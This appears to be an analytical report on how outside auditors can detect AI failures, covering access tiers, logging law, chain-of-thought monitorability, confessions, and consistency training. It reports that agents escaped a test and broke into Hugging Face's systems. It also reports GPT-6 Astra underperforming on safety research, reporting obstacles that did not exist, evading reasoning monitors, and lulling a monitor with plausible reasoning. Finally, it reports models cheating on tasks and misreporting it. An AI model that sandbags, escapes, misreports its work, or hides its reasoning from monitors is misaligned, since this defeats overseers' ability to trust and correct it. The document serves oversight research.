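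Another task was to detect when a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final prediction did no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.5), however many queries it had. With the raw score and all the internal layers, the AUROC rose to about 0.69 on average. These were small classifiers with five inputs, so the exact figures won't carry over to language models. But they show that black-box results reflect the real system only if the auditor is actually querying that system. With a public product, an auditor can also repeat the questions from an ordinary customer account and compare the answers.

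The last task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered questions about true and false statements, sometimes under instructions to deceive. An auditor with 3,000 example conversations but no access to internal layers had an average AUROC of 0.90. With access to one layer, it reached 0.92 using 100 examples and 0.98 using 3,000. Each further layer added at most 0.01. Starting from 100 examples, adding one layer therefore improved average detection more than adding 2,900 examples did.

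This advantage didn't carry over well to other kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the AUROC was close to 0.5 for two models. There, auditors that used only a summary of the token probabilities did better than those that could also see internal layers, possibly because the extra detail led them to learn features peculiar to the training examples. Auditors therefore need examples of the failures they are looking for as well as access, and records of past incidents are an obvious source.

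Access requirements may also need to differ between models. When the auditors had only the reply text, their AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. A rule that grants only black-box access might be tolerable for one model and inadequate for another.

Time also limits outside evaluators, who still get days rather than weeks, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

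The researchers did get a large volume of material, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers were therefore auditing AI agents with the help of other agents whose errors were also hard to spot.

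### Privacy, trade secrets and copying

Detailed records can amount to surveillance. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed this conflict between auditability and privacy. A medical agent that could make a catastrophic mistake must leave an audit trail, but that trail may contain intimate details about patients. The workshop's suggestions include layered audit trails, role-based access, and separate retention periods for routine data and evidence of incidents. Jenkins and colleagues propose judging an audit system by whether people can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

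For the office agent, the user might see that a check blocked the first email and that a colleague approved the second. The company would see both drafts and the rule that blocked the first. An outside auditor might get the whole sequence with code names instead of customers' names, and ask for the real names only if a finding depends on them. The auditor seldom needs a customer's name to tell whether the agent got around a rule.

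Companies also worry about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator who sees one company's training methods could take them to a rival. But the same information may reveal both a trade secret and a risk. If a model hides its errors because of how the company trained it, an auditor can hardly explain the fault without describing the training.

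Outsiders with ordinary access can already copy a system by training a cheaper model on its answers, and token probabilities would give them more to learn from. But an auditor may not need the full probabilities. Goyal and colleagues gave their lie detectors only eight numbers summarizing the probabilities for each reply. For deeper work, Casper and colleagues describe letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights. They also suggest secure research sites and legal agreements like those other industries use.

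Tiered disclosure is the best general reply to all three objections. *Expanding External Access* proposes three levels of access for evaluators: black-box with minimal information, grey-box with substantial information, and white-box with comprehensive information. The level should depend on what the evaluator is trying to find out. Measuring an error rate may need only the lowest level, while finding out why a model began to hide unfinished work would probably require the highest. Casper and colleagues add that auditors should always publish what access they had, since readers can't otherwise judge a finding of no problems.

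Tiered access solves little if the audited company decides who sees what. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on what each assessment needs. That access covers much of what black-box tests miss. But Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property and chooses which employees Apollo may interview.

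Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also cover publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

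The right to describe an omission is valuable because it lets readers see where the evidence is thin, but it is a weak protection because they can't tell whether the missing evidence would have changed the conclusion. The Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, and that reports always include the conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. That would take the decision away from the company while keeping dangerous details private.

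### Duties to keep records and admit auditors

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include hiring, education and law enforcement. Verma and colleagues describe related duties to maintain technical documentation and, in certain cases such as biometric systems, to have an independent organisation approved by a member state assess the system.

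None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Even then, the missing-field problem will remain. Article 12 describes the purposes logs should serve, such as identifying risks, but lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. A company could therefore keep extensive logs that don't show whether its agent had approval. The Act also sets a minimum retention period of six months, which would be short for an incident like the RubyGems attack. Many chatbots and office agents aren't high-risk systems, so Article 12 won't cover them.

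California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues point out that the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in began during an evaluation and didn't trigger the duty to report.

In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord provides for independent reviews but gives no clear instructions for conducting them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control instead of safety"). OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection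 for auditors against retaliation by the companies.

Courts may also obtain records that no reporting rule covers. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over its logs of such incidents if the company recorded the incidents and kept the logs.

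## How far can written reasoning and self-reports serve as evidence?

A model's chain of thought and its own account of its work are the easiest records for an auditor to read, because they are in ordinary language and seem to explain what happened. But the model generates them like any other text, so an auditor needs to know how often they expose a failure and how often they make one look harmless.

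A chain of thought is faithful if it states what actually led the model to its answer. It is monitorable if it helps an observer notice a problem. Suppose a model asked to repair a program writes, "The tests only try two inputs, so I'll return the right values for those two," followed by a page about good coding style that has no effect on the result. Most of that text is unfaithful, but anyone who reads the first sentence will catch the cheating. Suppose instead that a user gives a model the wrong date for a contract, and the reasoning faithfully sets out every step from that date to a wrong deadline. An observer who doesn't know the real date can't tell from the reasoning that the deadline is wrong.

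OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also includes outputs and other available evidence, which brings monitorability close to epistemic auditability. The main difference is that a monitor is usually software that a developer or deployer runs while the system is working, whereas an auditor comes from outside and often arrives months later.

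### Does the reasoning state what drove the answer?

Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 that tested faithfulness. Researchers added hints to the models' test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for picking wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints.

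Both models are now old, and these percentages may understate how faithful their reasoning was. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the text never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. But an auditor would still find it hard to tell whether a model used a hint that the text doesn't mention.

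Korbak and colleagues accept that reasoning text is an imperfect record but argue for preserving it anyway. A model working on a hard problem has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, and current models keep many of them in the text they write. Complicated misbehaviour would therefore probably leave a trace in the text, even if the text omitted other influences on the answer. The argument is much weaker for simple actions, which a model can take without writing out any steps.

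### Putting a number on monitorability

To measure monitorability, researchers need a set of runs in which they already know whether the problem occurred. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers had another model act as the monitor and scored the results with

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of problem cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of clean cases that it does not flag. Their product is g-mean². A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25. Accuracy can be misleading when problems are rare. If 2% of runs contain a problem, a monitor that never flags anything is 98% accurate, but its g-mean² is 0.

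The test suite has three kinds of test. Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Process tests check whether the monitor can tell how the model reached the answer. Outcome-property tests check whether it can recognise a property of the result, for instance that a program cheats on its tests.

The researchers found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. In practical settings, monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the actions. The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor could raise it without any change in the model.

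In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test sets, along with code for the metric (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Outsiders can run these tests on open models, but not on closed products that show only a summary of the reasoning.

### Less of the work is on the page

OpenAI also measures how well a model can control its own chain of thought. In a typical test, the model must answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A low score is good for monitoring because it suggests that the model can't easily choose what its reasoning reveals.

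AI models had little control over their written reasoning when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, that model succeeded in controlling its reasoning in 0.3% of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. An accompanying study of more than 13 models found success rates from 0.1% to 36.1%, mostly below 10%. One model used the word "XOR" despite a ban, noted the mistake, and then used the word four more times. At the time, OpenAI considered models' reasoning generally easy to monitor.

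GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, followed instructions about its chain of thought far more often than earlier models did. The Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports the results of OpenAI's test, which had more than 13,000 tasks. When reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed 60.9% of these instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. GPT-5.4's 0.3% isn't directly comparable because it comes from longer reasoning, which is harder to control.

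Controllability is an ability that a model may have without using. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing "a substantial decrease" in monitorability at most output lengths. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. It stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

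Part of that reassurance comes from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra would also receive half as many flags if each model committed 100 violations and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's and only 40 of Astra's. Astra did better on other alignment tests too, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the flags alone can't show how much.

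AISI found a similar trend in its own testing. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One of these properties is models' need to write out their working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned mental arithmetic and can dodge monitoring?"), a Chinese news report on the study, says that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

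This result bears on the argument of Korbak and colleagues, because a model that can solve longer problems without writing can do more that never appears in readable text. Written reasoning still has some protection in long tasks. When AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网 notes, the models were explicitly told to leave things out, and AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

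Some evidence comes from ordinary use at OpenAI, where researchers noticed that Astra was doing poor work on safety research tasks. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the reasoning in most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

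The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks under two descriptions. It met about 10% of a hidden list of requirements when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as capabilities work. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that the underperformance on safety tasks was strategic, and suggests that the model may find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly. Comparing the finished work revealed a difference that mostly didn't appear in the reasoning. An auditor can make the same kind of comparison without access to any reasoning text.

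### A monitor that missed more after reading the reasoning

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that companies now commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reviews the other model's actions and the reasoning behind them. In one AISI test, the reasoning hindered the monitor instead of helping it.

Exame, citing an OpenAI system card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's actions in a simulated security exercise and failed to flag 19% of the records that contained a violation. When it also received the full chain of thought, it failed to flag 51%.

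A monitor that becomes more lenient usually also raises fewer false alarms, and Exame gives no figure for those. But fewer false alarms could hardly make up for this many misses. With the reasoning, g-mean² would be only 0.49 × 1 = 0.49 even if the monitor never flagged a clean record. Without the reasoning, it would be higher unless the monitor wrongly flagged at least about 40% of clean records, since 0.81 × 0.60 is also about 0.49.

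A more serious gap is that the system card, according to Exame, doesn't state how many records the comparison used or explain why the monitor got worse. If there were only 20 violations, the monitor missed about 4 without the reasoning and 10 with it. Luck could account for a good part of a difference that small, but not if there were 200 violations.

The most likely explanation is that the reasoning plausibly justified actions the monitor would otherwise have flagged. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research into the same danger. Wen and colleagues found something similar in people, who accepted more wrong answers once the arguments for them became consistent. The monitor may also have attended less to the actions because the reasoning was so much longer.

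A third possibility is that the two models were too similar. AISI says models from the same family may share blind spots, so a monitor may accept bad reasoning from a related model. Repeating the test with another company's model would help settle this. But OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

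This is consistent with the finding in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading the reasoning usually helps. Admissions in the reasoning make a violation easier to catch, while excuses make it harder. If newer models write fewer admissions, as OpenAI found with Astra, the excuses will matter more.

Auditors can protect themselves by writing down a verdict on the actions before they read the reasoning. They may then add suspicions based on the reasoning, but they shouldn't drop any unless evidence outside the text supports the explanation. In AISI's simulation, this rule would have kept the share of missed violations at 19% or below, because every violation flagged from the actions alone would have stayed flagged. It would also have produced more false alarms, since auditors have to check even the explanations that turn out to be true.

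### Asking the model what it did

Self-reports have a similar weakness. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, and all five broke the rules unprompted in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. When asked about their behaviour, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. Even when they acknowledged a prohibited action, they often presented it as permitted.

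A report of this quality is worth much more when it admits a problem than when it denies one. Let *v* be the share of runs in which a model cheats and *a* the share of those in which it admits cheating. If it never confesses falsely, the probability that it cheated in a run where it admits nothing is

*v*(1 − *a*) / [*v*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *v*)]

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, so an auditor would start with a 12.6% estimate that it cheated in any given run. If it admitted cheating in half of the runs where it cheated, and never admitted it falsely, an admission would raise that estimate to 100%, but a denial would lower it only to 6.7%.

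Greenblatt usually got franker answers, perhaps partly because he asked only whether the model had completed all its instructions, which requires little interpretation. A model asked about prohibited actions must first judge which of its actions were prohibited. Auditors will probably learn more from narrow questions, such as which servers the model contacted, and can check the answers against the action log.

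Newer models won't necessarily report more honestly. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Why the report needs a reward of its own

Training can discourage honest reports without anyone intending it. Suppose a grader reads a model's answer and report together, and gives 1 point if the task looks complete and 0 if it doesn't. A model that has skipped a step gets 1 point if its report omits this and 0 if its report discloses it, so training favours omission. A bonus for honesty would change this only if it were larger than 1 point.

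Now suppose one grader scores the answer without seeing the report, and another scores the report only for accuracy. The report then can't change the model's score for the answer. The model earns a point for reporting the skipped step and nothing for hiding it. A model that did all the work and reports that accurately earns the same point, so a model gains nothing by failing on purpose.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer, reporting how well it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and didn't affect the reward for the answer. The trained model often confessed to shortcomings that its answers had hidden.

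The separation has to work in both directions, because a confession reward that also shaped the answer might favour failures that are easy to confess. Similarly, one of the rewards that Damani and colleagues tested favoured invalid answers with zero confidence.

Separate rewards also depend on a grader who can tell an honest report from a dishonest one. If the grader accepts a dishonest report, training will reward it. An honest report can also be wrong. If a model misreads a figure in a table and doesn't detect the mistake, its report won't mention it.

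### A third voice in the conversation

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) addresses the problem of self-knowledge by adding an observer to the usual roles of user and assistant. The observer runs on the same model as the assistant and can draw on the same internal computation, but its only job is to answer questions about the assistant accurately. Its replies never enter the assistant's part of the conversation. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer identified the claim as false.

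The researchers built the observer on a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, in two stages. The first stage used two kinds of example questions and answers. In one kind, the observer saw only a user's prompt and had to predict how the assistant would respond. In the other, the researchers gave the assistant a secret instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to work out the trait from the response.

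The second stage used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before it answers. In one task, the observer estimated the probability that the assistant would behave in a certain way if the prompt changed. The researchers compared this estimate with the assistant's actual responses and rewarded the observer using the Brier score. In the other task, the observer had to pick out a true statement about the assistant's future response from false statements, which were based on the responses of four other models. During both stages, further training kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

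The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect five kinds of misbehaviour that its training hadn't covered, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad transcript gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Separate observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, with the assistant reporting on itself | 0.877 |
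| Assistant trained on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| A stronger outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A decoder that puts the model's internal activity into words | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The observer ranked about 9 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, compared with about 17 for the outside model. The observer's lead over honesty training is smaller than it appears in the table, because adding an instruction to be honest raised that method's score to 0.884.

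The test sets varied greatly in size, with 1,500 cases of possible flattery, 146 of possible lying under pressure and 40 of possible cheating on code. If half of those 40 transcripts showed cheating, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the result for that test by 0.05 and the mean by 0.01. A few different transcripts could therefore noticeably shrink the 0.03 gap between the separate observer and the self-reporting assistant, although the observer did better on every test.

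The last row of the table suggests that sharing the assistant's internal computation helps, since larger models trained on the same data did much worse. But these larger models also did much worse than the outside model that had no such training. Learning to predict a different model's behavior may have made them worse monitors. If so, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of sharing that computation.

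These scores also rely on the token probabilities behind the observer's answers. When the observer reasoned first and then stated a probability in words, its mean AUROC was 0.823, up from 0.719 before the second stage of training. GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model that read the transcripts, scored 0.822. An outside auditor who received only the observer's text would therefore learn little that a good transcript monitor couldn't provide, at least with this version. The researchers suspect that a single stated number is too coarse to carry all the information in the probabilities.

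The study doesn't compare the observer with monitors that read a chain of thought, because the assistant's transcripts contained no reasoning. It also scores only yes-or-no judgements, but an auditor would often want the observer to explain what went wrong. Nobody has yet measured how accurate those explanations are.

Training the observer also improved other ways of checking the assistant. The score for asking the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892, while the score for the outside transcript monitor rose by only 0.020. If the assistant's misbehaviour had just become more obvious, the outside monitor should have gained more, so the ability to report accurately may have carried over from the observer role to the assistant role.

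Influence in the opposite direction would be more worrying, because training that taught the assistant to deceive might also corrupt the observer. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to avoid detection. An outside auditor can't see how a developer has trained either role, but could still test the observer by giving the assistant a secret instruction and checking whether the observer reports its effects.

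## When does reducing harm make failures harder to find?

Developers reduce harm by training models to avoid bad answers and by putting filters around the models. Both measures protect users from failures, but they can also remove evidence that would show an auditor something in the system is wrong. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends mainly on how much worse an error is when nobody notices it.

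### Weighing silent errors against caught ones

Let *S* be the average harm from a silent error and *C* the average harm from an error that someone catches. *C* is rarely zero, since a reader who spots a wrong answer has still lost time. If *e* is the error rate and *d* the share of errors that someone catches, the expected harm per answer is

*H* = *e*[(1 − *d*)*S* + *dC*]

In the earlier example, model A got 10% of its answers wrong and flagged 80% of those errors, while the more polished model B got 6% wrong and flagged 10%. If someone acts on every flag, their expected harms are

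A: 0.10 × (0.20*S* + 0.80*C*) = 0.020*S* + 0.080*C*

B: 0.06 × (0.90*S* + 0.10*C*) = 0.054*S* + 0.006*C*

For every 1,000 answers, switching from A to B removes 74 caught errors and adds 34 silent ones. B therefore does more harm than A when the harm from a silent error, *S*, is more than about 2.2 times (74/34) the harm from a caught one, *C*.

| Harm of a silent error | Model A, per 1,000 answers | Model B, per 1,000 answers |
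|---|---|---|
| Same as a caught one | 100 | 60 |
| 2 times | 120 | 114 |
| 5 times | 180 | 276 |
| 20 times | 480 | 1,086 |

One unit of harm is the harm from one caught error. For a clumsy sentence in a draft, the ratio of harm from an uncaught error to harm from a caught one is probably close to 1, so B is the better model. For prescriptions, A is much safer, because a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches leads to a phone call, while one that nobody catches may put a patient in hospital.

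The formula can also be written as

*H* = *eC* + *e*(1 − *d*)(*S* − *C*)

Every error causes harm *C*, and a silent one causes an additional *S* − *C*. So a change that lowers both the error rate and the silent failure rate reduces harm for any *S* greater than *C*. The conflict arises only when errors become rarer and silent failures become more common.

A drop in *d* is therefore not alarming on its own. Suppose A's developers fix the causes of 70 of its 80 flagged errors. Nobody is worse off, but the share of errors that are flagged falls from 80% to 33%, because 10 flagged errors and the same 20 silent ones remain.

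### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *S* as fixed, but the harm from a silent error usually grows until someone discovers it. Suppose a fault makes a model give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a certain question, and each person has an independent chance *d* of noticing. On average, 1/*d* people will receive the answer, up to and including the first person who notices. That is 1.25 people for model A and 10 for model B.

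In practice, people's chances of noticing the same wrong answer are not independent. An average *d* of 10% could mean that every error has a 10% chance of discovery, or that people always notice one kind of error in ten and never notice the rest. In the second case, most of B's faults could last indefinitely.

When a model repeats the same error, asking someone else also becomes a weaker check. Two human advisers tend to make different mistakes, so comparing their advice exposes some of those mistakes. But two people who consult the same model may get the same wrong answer and take the agreement as confirmation. The tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested often repeated the same false name.

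Developers also learn what to repair from visible failures. Suppose they fix a quarter of the remaining flagged errors every month and never find the silent ones. A's 100 errors per thousand answers fall to about 54 after three months and 23 after a year. B's 60 errors fall to only 57 and then 54. Real developers find some silent failures by testing, so the gap would probably be smaller, but a model that starts with more errors can end up with fewer if a larger share of its errors are flagged.

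The comparison also leaves out some factors that favour B. Suppose A raises false alarms on 26.8% of its correct answers, as the agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* did, and each false alarm does a tenth as much harm as a caught error. Then B is worse only if *S* is more than 2.9 times *C*. B's errors may also be smaller than A's, in which case the two models need different values of *S*.

### When redundancy hides a fault

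Engineers of fault-tolerant systems have long dealt with a similar problem. Suppose three computers calculate the same control signal for an aircraft, and a voting device passes on the value that at least two of them agree on. If one computer breaks, the signal is still correct and the pilot notices nothing, which engineers call fault masking. If the voting device doesn't report the disagreement, nobody repairs the broken computer, and a second failure leaves the aircraft without a reliable majority.

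Suppose each of the three computers has a 1% chance of failing in any month, independently of the others. The chance of losing the majority within three years is about 1% if the system reports failures and mechanics repair them monthly, but about 22% if the system masks failures without reporting them. After almost six years without repairs, the three computers together are less reliable than a single computer.

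Fault-tolerant systems usually report the faults they mask. These reports are useful only if someone can act on them, so they matter less for the hardware of a deep-space probe.

Some AI systems use voting too. A developer can ask a model the same question five times and show the user the most common answer. If the model is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and its attempts are independent, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. Suppose an update then doubles the model's error rate to 20%. The majority is still right 94.2% of the time, and users may not notice the decline for a while. The developer can see the share of unanimous votes fall from 59% to 33% without knowing any of the correct answers, but only if the system keeps the vote counts.

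Voting can't correct a fault that all the voters share. Hardware components tend to wear out at different times, but identical programs contain the same mistakes, so engineers sometimes have a different team design each program. Five copies of one language model are more like identical programs. Voting can correct an occasional error in one or two copies, but if all five learned the same error in training, they will agree on the wrong answer.

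### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training goes further than voting by changing the model so that its answers vary less. It rewards similar outputs across repeated attempts or related prompts, and it costs little because it needs few human-written answers. But consistent answers can still be wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tests what this training does to models that already misbehave.

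The two researchers, from the UK's AISI, took open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and deliberately gave each one a fault. Some learned reward hacking, exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. Others learned emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for example on risky financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. A third group relied on spurious correlations, such as rating a restaurant by whether the review mentions its ambiance. The last group was sycophantic and confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

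The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training in more than 600 runs and measured how often each fault appeared before and after. The two methods with the largest effects both use pairs of prompts that differ only in a biasing cue, such as the user's own wrong answer. One trains the model to give the same output with and without the cue, and the other trains it to have the same internal activity.

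| Fault | Change when matching internal activity | Change when matching outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlations | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how stable a fault is. The reward-hacking models tried many tricks, while the sycophantic ones followed a rigid template of validation and praise. Pressure to be consistent tends to remove behaviour that varies between attempts and strengthen behaviour that stays the same.

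Their experiments complicate this explanation. Several of the methods generate a few candidate answers and train on the one with the highest score. This should increase misbehaviour only if higher-scoring answers are worse, but the scores had little connection with misbehaviour. Training a model on a single answer of its own, without selection, also reduced reward hacking, by 7.1 points. It left sycophancy almost unchanged, while two methods that scored or revised answers raised it by 4.2 and 7.8 points. So training on its own output may be enough to remove a model's unstable faults, while selection and revision may strengthen the stable ones.

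The faults that survive may also be hard to find, which is a concern for auditors. Disagreement between repeated answers is a sign of failure, and consistency training removes it. Sycophantic errors are also unusually likely to go unnoticed, because the person best placed to catch them already believes the wrong answer. This concern is an inference from Africa and Mani's results, since they measured how often the models misbehaved, not how easily anyone noticed. Each model also had only one planted fault, so they did not observe silent failures replacing visible ones within a single model.

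Ordinary assistants may be less vulnerable. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1, but changed it by an average of −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. Earlier researchers had used the two paired-prompt methods to reduce sycophancy. Their models usually answered well when the cue was absent, so training them to match those answers taught them to answer well when it was present too.

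Africa and Mani advise developers to deal with sycophancy before consistency training and to test again afterwards. Their results are a good reason to make the second test broad. After consistency training, the average score on a separate measure of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

### Good behaviour with the cause still there

Testing again helps only if the tests can distinguish a repaired model from one that merely behaves well during them. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* that tests may not be able to do this. They altered three small safety-trained models. The altered versions refused direct harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals, and a classifier based on the models' internal states rated both equally safe.

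The researchers then disturbed the models' internal states. The altered versions complied with 54% to 86% of harmful requests and the originals with 3% to 48%. The two versions in each pair differed by 34 to 77 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what ordinary tests certify and what such an intervention reveals.

The researchers created this gap on purpose, in models with only 2 to 3 billion parameters, so the experiment shows that the gap can exist but not how common it is. They also tested four released safety-trained models and found no large gap, although one showed a modest difference. Still, a low rate of harmful answers is compatible with two very different situations, and an auditor who can only send questions to a model can't tell which one applies.

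A model's written reasoning might help reveal failures, but penalising the model for bad reasoning can teach it to stop writing that reasoning down without changing what it does. Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought out of their reward systems. Anthropic reported in an April 2026 risk update that it had failed to do so in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had exposed the reasoning to the code that calculates rewards, in tasks involving computer interfaces, office work and some science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

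Anthropic says it doesn't know whether this significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. It reports that replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase didn't harm its performance on mathematics problems, which suggests that the model doesn't rely on hidden information encoded in its wording. That test can't show whether the model has become more likely to leave things out of its reasoning.

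Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other cases. A separate error exposed a tiny share of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training, and Opus 4's reasoning was exposed because Anthropic had been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid such exposure. Redwood Research estimates that someone could have found the later error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours. That estimate is plausible because, if 8% of episodes have a fault, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them 99.98% of the time. For the earlier error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, the chance would be below 1%.

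Redwood Research praises Anthropic for disclosing the errors. It doubts that they are the main reason Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do. The errors still weaken the evidence from monitoring, because when a monitor finds nothing suspicious in these models' reasoning, an auditor has to allow for the possibility that training removed the suspicious parts. Later models could inherit the problem if developers train them on the affected models' transcripts.

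### A safeguard that users couldn't see

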